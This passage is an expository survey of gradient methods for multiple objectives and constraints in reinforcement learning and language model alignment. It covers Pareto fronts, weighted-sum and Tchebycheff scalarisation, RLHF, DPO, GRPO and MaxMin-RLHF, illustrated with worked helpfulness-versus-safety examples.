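# Gradient methods for multiple objectives and constraints in reinforcement learning and language model alignment

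## The problem of several rewards and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Most of the theory assumes a single reward, but most applications have several goals. A reservoir operator wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. A chatbot developer wants replies that help the user and do no harm. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies such problems, and the same mathematics is now used in language model alignment, the effort to make language models behave as their developers and users intend.

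### Policies and the policy gradient

A policy $\pi_\theta$ is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, which in a language model are the billions of numbers in its network. For a robot, an action is a motor command. For a language model, it is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Many alignment formulas treat the whole reply as one action.

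Run a policy from start to finish and it collects rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2, \dots$ Their sum is the return, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The difficulty is that nobody can differentiate a human verdict or a pass/fail test with respect to $\theta$. The policy gradient gets around this by differentiating the probabilities instead. If $R$ is the return of one run, $s_t$ the situation at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action taken there, then

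$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[R\,\sum_t \nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

In practice, the algorithm samples some runs, scores them, and shifts $\theta$ so that the log-probability of each action taken moves in proportion to the return. Ronald Williams's 1992 REINFORCE algorithm does little more than this. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so later algorithms replace $R$ with an *advantage*, which is the return minus a baseline. The baseline is typically an estimate of the usual return in that situation. A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and a good one removes much of the noise. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), long the standard choice for language models, also clips its updates to discourage any one batch of samples from moving the policy far.

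### Dominance and the Pareto front

Now let each step return several rewards. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, formalise this as a multi-objective Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function; in the multi-objective version the reward function yields a vector. The expected return becomes a vector too,

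$$\mathbf{J}(\theta)=(J_1(\theta),\dots,J_k(\theta)),$$

and each component is an *objective* with its own policy gradient $g_i=\nabla J_i(\theta)$. There is still only one set of parameters to move. A small step $\eta d$ changes objective $i$ by about $\eta\, g_i\cdot d$, so if $g_i\cdot g_j<0$, following one objective's gradient lowers the other objective to first order. This is *gradient conflict*. Parameters from which no small step improves every objective to first order are *Pareto stationary*.

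The vector costs us a complete ranking. Any two numbers compare, but one policy may be more helpful than another and less safe, and then nothing in the problem settles which is better. What remains is a partial ranking. Policy $\pi$ *dominates* policy $\pi'$ if

$$J_i(\pi)\ge J_i(\pi')\ \text{for every } i,\quad\text{and}\quad J_j(\pi)>J_j(\pi')\ \text{for at least one } j.$$

A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no available policy dominates it. The *Pareto front* is the set of objective vectors that the Pareto optimal policies achieve. Roijers and colleagues use "Pareto front" for the policies themselves, whereas *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "Pareto set" for the policies and "Pareto front" for their values. The second convention is clearer because many different policies can share the same values.

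An invented case makes this concrete. A user sends a prompt that touches on something risky, and the model has three possible replies, with these scores for (helpfulness, safety):

- A = (10, 0), a full answer with no precautions
- B = (0, 10), a flat refusal
- C = (4, 4), a cautious partial answer

A policy for this prompt consists of three probabilities $p_A, p_B, p_C$ that add up to 1, and its objective vector is $(10p_A+4p_C,\ 10p_B+4p_C)$. If the policy must always give the same reply, all three replies are Pareto optimal. A is the most helpful and least safe, B is the safest and least helpful, and C is between them on both objectives, so no reply dominates another. C is Pareto optimal despite having the lowest total because dominance compares each objective separately.

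A claim that a policy is Pareto optimal is incomplete unless it specifies which policies count as "available" in the definition. Roijers and colleagues discuss a problem of this kind, adapted from a 1982 example by White, in which three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). All three are Pareto optimal among policies that repeat one action forever, but the third may not be when policies can switch between actions.

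### Three ways to pose the problem

Since dominance leaves many candidates standing, someone has to add information about what they want. The most common way is to fix non-negative preference weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ that sum to 1 and maximise the *weighted sum*:

$$\max_\theta\ \sum_{i=1}^k w_i J_i(\theta).$$

Expectation is linear, so this is the same as giving the agent the single reward $\sum_i w_i r_i$ at each step. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then works unchanged, which is the main reason the method is popular.

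Alternatively, one objective can be singled out for maximisation while the others only have to reach set levels $b_i$:

$$\max_\theta\ J_1(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\theta)\ge b_i\ \text{ for } i=2,\dots,k.$$

This is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Authors often write the limits as ceilings on expected costs, which only flips the sign. Constraints express a different preference from a weighted sum, in which enough helpfulness can make up for any loss of safety. Under constraints, as Roijers and colleagues put it, every policy that breaks a limit is worse than every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise.

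The remaining option is to postpone the choice. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the set of Pareto optimal parameters,

$$\mathcal{P}=\{\theta:\ \text{no } \theta' \text{ has } \mathbf{J}(\theta') \text{ dominating } \mathbf{J}(\theta)\},$$

and look for policies $\theta^{(1)},\dots,\theta^{(N)}$ in $\mathcal{P}$ whose objective vectors cover the front reasonably well. A user then picks one. The full front can be enormous, so algorithms settle for an approximation.

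Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward, which suggests that methods for several rewards may be unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues do not deny that problems can often be converted into that form, but they object that the conversion may not be possible in advance and can make the problem harder to solve. A transport planner may have to weigh delays against pollution before the price of pollution credits is known. A committee may be unable to put a price on a spoiled view but can easily choose between two finished plans. If what people want is a non-linear function of the totals, the converted rewards may no longer add up over time, as standard algorithms require them to.

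Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022), in *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning*, also criticise how engineers usually choose weights, which is by trial and error. The relation between weights and outcomes can be non-linear, so doubling the weight on power output need not double the power. Each attempt is therefore a guess, and the engineer ends up making trade-offs that whoever runs the reservoir should make. The paper cites work on engaging a wet clutch quickly and smoothly. A first study used one combined reward and got acceptable results. A later one examined the policies that several different utility functions produced and found some that were better than the published ones.

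In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization*, Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out that training many policies takes too much computation at the scale of language models, while a single policy trained for fixed weights needs retraining whenever the preferences change. Much of the research on language models is about methods that fall between these two options.

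### RLHF, DPO and GRPO

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts from comparisons. Annotators see two replies to a prompt and mark the better one, $y_w$, and the worse one, $y_l$. A reward model $r(x,y)$ is then fitted on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Next, PPO or a similar algorithm trains the policy on

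$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own replies. It penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is included because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was fitted to. RLHF with a single reward model can therefore be seen as already having two objectives, reward and closeness to the reference, with $\beta$ setting their relative weight.

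Further reward models can enter this formula as part of the reward or as a constraint. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, describe the usual multi-objective version, which replaces $r$ with the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i r_i$ and trains a separate model for every weight vector of interest. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, instead keeps helpfulness as the reward and treats harm as a cost with a limit. Li and colleagues apply that limit to every reply, $c(x,y)\le 0$, while Paunova (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, applies it to the average, $\mathbb{E}[c]\le\epsilon$. With a limit of zero, a model whose replies have a cost of +5 half the time and −5 the other half satisfies the average condition but violates the per-reply condition half the time.

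*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. The KL-penalised problem above has an exact solution, $\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies in a comparison share the prompt, so that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula and leaves a loss in the policy alone:

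$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\tfrac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)\Big].$$

If training starts from the reference model, both ratios are initially 1 and the loss is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

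Each objective has its own preference pairs and hence its own loss $\mathcal{L}_i$. The simplest way to combine the losses, described in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), is to minimise $\sum_i w_i\mathcal{L}_i$. In the example with three replies, helpfulness annotators would rank A over C over B and safety annotators the reverse, so every pair in one dataset contradicts a pair in the other. The rankings also don't record how much better one reply is than another. If C's rewards were (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), both rankings would stay the same, and only how often annotators disagree could reveal the difference.

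*Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a relative of PPO. PPO trains a second network to estimate the typical return; GRPO does without it and samples a group of $G$ replies to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The advantage of reply $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and every token in the reply receives it. Because the advantage is entirely a comparison with the other replies, the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, users of GRPO often draw far more samples per prompt than users of PPO do. The standard version puts the KL penalty directly into the loss. Some recent recipes for mathematical reasoning drop it, among them *AgentMath* (2025), whose stated reason is to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026).

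Several rewards usually enter GRPO as a sum, before the normalisation. Take four replies to a mathematics problem, each with one point for a correct answer and one for the required format, and suppose that the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 1 and the standard deviation about 0.71, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. One of the two middle replies may be correct and badly formatted, the other wrong and tidy, and the update treats them alike. (Dividing by the standard deviation has side effects of its own when there are several rewards.)

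DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, was trained with several such rewards, added in stages. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), R1's precursor, R1-Zero, was trained only on rewards for accuracy and format. R1 added a reward for language consistency because R1-Zero tended to mix languages, and a later round of GRPO added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

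### Why the objectives conflict

On some prompts, helpfulness and safety conflict more or less by construction. If a user asks for something dangerous, a more complete answer can do more harm, and a refusal is harmless largely because it doesn't help the user. A model trained hard on one of these objectives will tend to learn the matching habit, answering fully or refusing, and carry it over to other prompts.

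Li and colleagues measured how much training on one reward changes the score on another. They took a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, that had already been trained on example replies, and trained it further with PPO on one reward at a time, using the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The starting model scored 2.33 on helpfulness and 1.78 on harmlessness. Training for helpfulness alone changed these scores to 9.52 and −11.77, while training for harmlessness alone changed them to −7.21 and 13.05. The units are arbitrary, so the share of harmless replies is easier to interpret. It fell from 69% to 39% with training for helpfulness and rose to 99% with training for harmlessness. On a second dataset, HH-RLHF, the scores moved in the same directions as on the first.

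Helpfulness can improve without reducing safety. In the same experiment, methods that trained on both rewards together finished above the starting model on both, and the best balanced of them scored 7.48 and 7.92 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The starting model was therefore dominated, and both scores could improve before any trade-off was necessary. The single-reward runs did involve a trade-off, since each scored higher than the joint run on its own objective but lower on the other.

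Conflicts between rewards can also be mild and unrelated to harm. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) cites DeepSeek's report that R1's language-consistency reward made the model's output more readable but slightly lowered its performance. DeepSeek kept the reward, in effect judging that more readable reasoning was worth the small loss in performance.

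## Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

The weighted sum is the easiest formulation to train. Whether it can reach every Pareto optimal trade-off depends mostly on whether the policy may randomise. Ye and Liu (2021), in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent*, repeat a common warning that when the objectives are non-convex, a weighted sum finds only the Pareto optimal points on the convex envelope of the front. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, make the same criticism for language models, writing that fixed weights "provably fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts".

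Suppose the model must always give the same one of the three replies from the earlier example, A = (10, 0), B = (0, 10) and C = (4, 4). With weight $w$ on helpfulness and $1-w$ on safety, A scores $10w$, B scores $10(1-w)$ and C scores 4. One of the two weights is at least ½, so the better of A and B always scores at least 5. No weights therefore select C, even though it is Pareto optimal among fixed replies. On a graph, C lies below the straight line from A to B. Maximising a weighted sum means moving a straight line outward until it reaches the last of the three points, which is always A or B.

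If the model can randomise, choosing A and B with equal probability gives expected scores of (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. C is then no longer Pareto optimal, so it doesn't matter that the weighted sum never selects it. For any policy that gives C with probability $p_C$, splitting that probability equally between A and B raises both objectives by $p_C$. The Pareto optimal policies are therefore exactly the mixtures of A and B. Their values lie on the line $J_1+J_2=10$, and every one of them maximises the weighted sum with equal weights.

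### Why randomisation fills the dents

In general, the set of achievable expected returns is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Suppose we toss a biased coin once at the start to choose between two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, picking $\pi$ with probability $\lambda$, and then follow the chosen policy. The expected returns are $\lambda\mathbf{J}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\mathbf{J}(\pi')$. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the segment between $\mathbf{J}(\pi)$ and $\mathbf{J}(\pi')$.

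This argument needs a policy that remembers the coin. Reinforcement learning algorithms usually look for *stationary* policies, which choose according to the current state alone. For them the proof goes through the *occupancy measure*, the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$d_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big],\qquad J_i(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d_\pi(s,a)\,r_i(s,a).$$

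The returns are linear in $d$, even though they are not linear in the action probabilities. An occupancy measure also has to balance. The visits to a state must equal the starts there plus the arrivals from elsewhere,

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s',\qquad d\ge 0,$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. Conversely, any $d$ that meets these conditions comes from a stationary policy, namely $\pi(a\mid s)=d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}d(s,a')$ wherever the denominator is positive. With finitely many states and actions, these linear conditions cut out a polytope, a bounded shape with flat sides. A linear map turns a polytope into another polytope, so the achievable returns form one too, and deterministic policies supply its corners.

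Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the set is convex for stationary policies and note that this also follows from the older theory of constrained Markov decision processes, citing Kallenberg (1983). They say researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular, and cite the surveys by Roijers and by Hayes as examples. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, and Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, show that the set is a polytope in finite problems. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove the corresponding result for long-run average costs.

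Mixing two policies' action probabilities half and half does not, in general, land halfway between their returns. Luo and Pappas give the correction for two deterministic policies that differ in one state. If the first policy spends a fraction $\nu_1$ of its time in that state and the second a fraction $\nu_2$, then to land a share $b$ of the way towards the first policy's averages, the mixture must copy the first policy there with probability

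$$\alpha=\frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1+(1-b)\,\nu_2}.$$

With $\nu_1=0.6$, $\nu_2=0.2$ and $b=0.5$, that is 75% of visits.

A policy is *weakly Pareto optimal* if no other policy does strictly better on every objective at once. Because the set of achievable value vectors is convex, every such policy maximises some weighted sum of the objectives. To see why, let $v$ be the policy's value vector. The vectors that beat $v$ on every objective also form a convex set, and none of them is achievable. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a hyperplane between the two sets. Let $w$ be perpendicular to it, pointing towards the vectors that beat $v$. No component of $w$ can be negative, since those vectors extend without limit along every objective. Rescaling $w$ to sum to 1 gives weights for which $v$ maximises the weighted sum.

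Grand-Clément (2026) gives this proof in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and adds that, when the set is a polytope, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum whose weights are all positive. Conversely, any policy that maximises a weighted sum with all positive weights is Pareto optimal, whatever the shape of the set. If some weights are zero, a policy that is not Pareto optimal can also maximise the sum. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, two actions are worth (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). They tie if all the weight is on the first objective, although the second action is better on the other objective.

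### Flat faces

The theorem guarantees that each point on the front maximises the weighted sum for some weights, but other points may tie with it, as they usually do in the example. At equal weights, all mixtures of A and B tie at 5. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, A is the only maximiser, and at 0.49 and 0.51, B is. A developer who wants 70% A and 30% B therefore can't single out that mixture by choosing weights.

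Lu, Herman and Yu attribute the narrow range of solutions that weighted-sum algorithms find in practice to this and to the habit of looking for deterministic policies. Most Pareto optimal values need a stochastic policy, but almost all weights select a corner of the polytope, which a deterministic policy can achieve. Even the exact weights for a flat face would yield only an arbitrary point on it. Li, Ju and Shroff point out that with more objectives, a front can also include faces of low dimension, such as a lone edge in a problem with three objectives, and sampled weights will almost never expose them.

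As a remedy, Lu, Herman and Yu propose adding the same strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as their entropy, to every reward. This rounds off the flat faces, so that each set of weights has a single best policy and a small change in the weights changes that policy only slightly. They built a learning algorithm called CAPQL on this idea and report that its results on simulated robot tasks varied less between random seeds than those of other weighted-sum methods.

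The KL penalty in RLHF has the same effect. With a weighted sum as the reward, the exact solution behind DPO becomes

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big),$$

which is unique for each $w$. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a formula of the same form for each policy improvement step, with learned estimates of long-run value in place of the rewards. Suppose that the reference model gives A, B and C equal probability. With $\beta=2$, a weight of 0.5 on helpfulness gives expected scores of (4.8, 4.8), a weight of 0.6 gives (6.6, 3.0) and a weight of 0.7 gives (8.0, 1.7). The weights now work as a dial. The price is that C keeps some probability, so the scores add up to a little less than 10. A smaller $\beta$ brings the policy closer to the front and makes the dial touchier: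 with $\beta=0.5$, moving the weight from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the scores from (4.9, 4.9) to (9.7, 0.2).

### When the guarantee fails

Everything so far assumes that the policy is allowed to randomise, but sometimes it isn't. Grand-Clément mentions healthcare, where a doctor would find it hard to explain that a random number generator had helped to choose the treatment. A language model that always outputs its most probable token is also deterministic. The problem is less severe when the objectives are averages over prompts. If a hundred equally common prompts each offer the same three replies, a deterministic model can answer fifty in full and refuse the other fifty, for an average score of (5, 5). The dents matter most when a few situations account for most of the average.

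A stochastic policy can also fail if its parameters are too restrictive. Imagine a model that decides twice, independently and each time with probability $\theta$, whether to comply. Two decisions to comply produce A, two refusals produce B, and one of each produces the half-hearted C. Then

$$J_1=10\theta^2+8\theta(1-\theta),\qquad J_2=10(1-\theta)^2+8\theta(1-\theta).$$

At $\theta=½$ the scores are (4.5, 4.5), which falls short of (5, 5) because the model cannot make its second decision agree with its first. Raising $\theta$ always raises $J_1$ and lowers $J_2$, so every value of $\theta$ is Pareto optimal within this family. But for any weights, the weighted sum is a curve in $\theta$ that bends upward, so its maximum is at A or B and never at a trade-off between them. This front is dented, and the warning about weighted sums applies here. A model whose second decision could depend on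 its first would not have this dent.

Memory also matters when the objectives come from different environments, such as when one robot controller must work on both ice and tarmac. Grand-Clément shows that the values of stationary policies can then form a non-convex set. Allowing policies with memory makes the set convex, by the coin argument. However, maximising even an equally weighted sum over two such environments is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

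Even when the set of achievable values is convex, the weighted sum may not be a concave function of the parameters, so gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum. In the two-decision model with a weight of 0.55 on helpfulness, the best choice is A, worth 5.5, but gradient ascent from any $\theta$ below 0.25 ends at B, worth 4.5. For neural policies, *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves convergence to Pareto stationary parameters, which may not be Pareto optimal. Replacing the weighted sum with another formula does not remove this difficulty, since any method that follows local gradients can get stuck.

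Finally, the user's preferences may not be linear. Luo and Pappas give the example of a sensor whose hardware wear grows more than proportionally with how often it transmits, so no fixed penalty per transmission is right. They prove that if the utility strictly improves with each objective, the best policy is still Pareto optimal and is a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies, where $K$ is the number of objectives. However, the mixture can lie inside a flat face, where no weights make it the only optimum. If the utility in the running example is the product $J_1J_2$, the best policy is the even mixture, with utility 25, while A and B each have utility 0. The even mixture maximizes the weighted sum only when the weights are equal, and then A and B score just as high.

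### The charge against fixed weights in alignment

Lu, Wang and colleagues cite the surveys by Roijers and Hayes for the general result. They argue that the limitation is especially serious for language models because sampling from a parameterised policy makes the map from parameters to objectives highly non-linear and non-convex.

The map from parameters to objective values may well be non-convex, but that alone does not make the front non-convex. Suppose a model gives reply A with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ and otherwise B. Then $J_1=10\,\sigma(\theta)$ is an S-shaped function of $\theta$, neither convex nor concave, while the points $(J_1,J_2)$ trace out a straight line. Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach depends on the shape of the set of achievable values, and sampling tends to make that set convex. Ye and Liu make a similar unsupported inference from non-convex objectives to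 a non-convex front, although the conclusion is more plausible in their main setting, supervised learning, where a network usually gives one output for each input instead of sampling.

The experiments of Lu, Wang and colleagues meet most of the conditions above. The model samples its replies. The rewards are 0-or-1 scores for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and the objectives are plain averages of these scores. There is only one environment, since all three objectives score the same replies. The remaining possible obstacles are restricted parameters and local optima. Restricted parameters are less of a problem for a language model than for the two-decision model, because each token depends on the tokens before it. The model can choose between two behaviours at random in its opening words, then continue with the chosen behaviour. A finite network might still be unable to produce both behaviours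 well, but that would have to be shown for the specific model, since it does not follow from the general theorem.

Local optima and uneven learning are more plausible objections to fixed weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues observe that some objectives reach their ceiling early and keep receiving the same share of the update. This is a sensible reason to change the weights during training, whatever the shape of the front. They compared their method with three fixed weight vectors, and a win in that comparison can show that the method trains better than those three, but not that every fixed setting would have failed.

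### Tchebycheff scalarisation

When a front does have dents, or when the weights need to pick out a point on a flat face, the usual alternative is *Tchebycheff scalarisation*. It looks at how far each objective falls short of its own best achievable value $J_i^*$ and minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ \lambda_i\,\big(J_i^*+\iota-J_i(\pi)\big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are preference weights and $\iota$ is a small positive constant that can be ignored here.

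In the example, the best value of each objective is 10. Among fixed replies with equal weights, the largest weighted shortfall is 5 for A and B and 3 for C, so the method picks C. It also picks C for any other weight on helpfulness between 0.375 and 0.625. Among randomised policies, it correctly drops C and mixes A and B. If the policy gives A with probability $p$ and otherwise B, the shortfalls are $10(1-p)$ and $10p$, and their weighted values are equal when $p=\lambda_1$. A weight of 0.7 on helpfulness therefore gives a policy that chooses A 70% of the time, a mix that no weighted sum can single out.

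Qiu and colleagues prove that as the weights range over all positive values, the minimisers cover every weakly Pareto optimal policy, whether or not policies may randomise. If the minimiser is unique, it is Pareto optimal. If it isn't, some minimisers may be dominated, because it can be possible to improve one objective without making any other worse and still have the same largest shortfall. They also analyse a version that replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which better distinguishes Pareto optimal policies from those that are only weakly Pareto optimal.

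The maximum has a kink wherever two shortfalls are equal, and the optimum often lies exactly there. Plain gradient steps follow only the objective that is currently worst and can hop back and forth across the kink. Qiu and colleagues rewrite the problem as a game to avoid this:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{u}\ \sum_i u_i\,\lambda_i\,\big(J_i^*+\iota-J_i(\pi)\big),\qquad u_i\ge 0,\ \sum_i u_i=1.$$

Their algorithm gradually shifts the weights $u$ towards the objectives with the largest shortfalls. It trains an extra policy for each objective to estimate $J_i^*$, and trains the main policy on the rewards weighted by $u_i\lambda_i$, so each update to the main policy is still a weighted-sum update, but with changing weights. For one setting of the preferences, the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$. This guarantee covers finite problems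 with stochastic policies, and they leave an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies as an open question. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines the same scalarisation with an actor-critic method, which trains a policy alongside a network that estimates its returns, to explore different Pareto stationary solutions.

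### Looking after the worst-off group

The objectives can also be the preferences of different groups of people. A developer may then want to maximise the expected reward of whichever group fares worst, $\max_\pi\min_u J_u(\pi)$. This is Tchebycheff scalarisation with equal weights and one target shared by all groups in place of the separate $J_i^*$. Grand-Clément notes that this rule can tie two policies when one is plainly better, as with expected rewards of (1, 1) and (1, 2), and that it never selects some Pareto optimal policies. In the same problem, it ranks a policy with expected rewards of (½, 4) below both.

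Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, apply the rule to language models. Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everyone's comparisons, and they show that this model reproduces an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Their method instead fits a separate reward model to each group of annotators. To form the groups, it alternates between assigning each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices and refitting the models. At each round of policy training, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and takes a PPO step on that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

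They also prove what they call an impossibility result. Under their assumptions, a policy trained on the pooled reward model falls short of a group's ideal policy by at least an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. But when two groups have different ideal policies, no single policy can match both, including the max-min policy. The theorem is a good argument against pooling, but it doesn't show whether max-min is better than, say, an equally weighted sum of the separate reward models.

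The experiments leave the same question open. In the larger one, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the trained model was Tulu2-7B, a small open model. With ten majority annotators for every minority annotator, the pooled reward model predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's only 42%, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4 then compared the trained models with the original on 50 prompts. On one pair of preferences, training on the pooled reward gave win rates of 55% by the majority's standard and 45% by the minority's, while MaxMin-RLHF scored 57.5% and 60%. With so few prompts, the 2.5-point difference for the majority means little, but the 15-point difference for the minority is large. But all the baselines used a single pooled reward model, so the gain may come from the separate reward models, the max-min rule, or both.

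A practical problem with the max-min rule is that reward models have no natural zero. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward in one group's model would fit that group's comparisons just as well. The other group would then almost always count as the worst off, and the policy would train for it alone. A weighted sum is immune to such shifts because they add the same constant to every policy's score. Tchebycheff scalarisation is immune too, since the shift also raises $J_i^*$ and cancels. (Neither is immune to stretching one group's rewards.)

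### The utility of the average and the average utility

With any non-linear utility $u$, there is a choice that weighted sums never force on anyone. The utility can apply to the average returns or to each outcome separately:

$$u\big(\mathbb{E}[R_1],\dots,\mathbb{E}[R_k]\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\big[u(R_1,\dots,R_k)\big],$$

where $R_i$ is the total of reward $i$ in a single run. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two are equal. Otherwise they can recommend opposite policies.

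Let the utility be the lower of the two scores. The even mixture of A and B averages (5, 5), and the utility of that average is 5, the highest possible. But every reply the mixture produces is either A or B, each with a utility of 0, so the mixture's average utility is 0. C has a utility of 4 every time, which makes it the best choice when utility is calculated for each reply. If average scores are compared instead, C is dominated, and no weights or Tchebycheff preferences applied to those averages will select it over the mixtures.

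MaxMin-RLHF uses the utility of the average. It averages each group's reward over prompts and replies before taking the minimum, so a model can score well by pleasing one group on half the prompts and the other group on the rest. That may be acceptable if everyone uses the model often and the good replies make up for the bad, but it is much less acceptable for safety, because a later refusal doesn't undo a dangerous answer. Similarly, the harm limit in Safe RLHF can be read as a limit on average harm or on the harm of each reply.

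Average utility is easy to train for when a language model receives its rewards at the end of a reply. The developer computes the lower score for each reply and uses it as an ordinary single reward. When rewards arrive over many steps, this is harder, because the utility of a run depends on totals that are still building up. For example, an agent might act twice, choosing (5, 0) or (0, 5) each time, with the lower total again as the utility. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step ends with (5, 5) half the time and with (10, 0) or (0, 10) otherwise, for an average utility of 2.5. A policy that keeps track of what it has earned can pick the missing reward at the second step and get a utility of 5 every time. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) calls average utility the *expected scalarised return*. It extends the standard equations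 of dynamic programming to include the time and the reward accumulated so far. For smooth utilities and a fixed number of objectives, the resulting algorithm computes an approximately optimal policy.

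## Producing a range of trade-offs

Every method so far needs someone to state their preferences before training starts, which is often impossible. Users of the same chatbot want different balances of helpfulness and caution, and a robot's operator may want speed today and a long battery life tomorrow. The developer then has to offer a range of trade-offs. They can train many policies, fit a continuous curve of policies, train one policy that takes the preference weights as input, or merge a few specialized policies after training.

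### One policy per weight vector

The simplest approach is to pick a grid of weight vectors and train a policy for each. With weights in steps of 0.1, the number of runs grows from 11 for two objectives to 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Objective Multi-Solution Transport*, note that in the worst case the number of weight vectors needed to explore the whole front grows exponentially with the number of objectives. They aim for partial coverage instead. Their method trains a few models for many objectives, for example 5 models for 30 clients with different data, and repeatedly rematches models with objectives so that each model specialises in a subset.

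PGMORL, which Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, tries to spend the training budget where it will help most. It begins by training several policies briefly with PPO, each on a different, evenly spaced weight vector. For each policy and each objective it then fits a curve that predicts how much the objective would rise if training continued for a fixed number of iterations with weight $w$ on that objective:

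$$\Delta(w)=A\,\frac{e^{a(w-b)}-1}{e^{a(w-b)}+1}+c.$$

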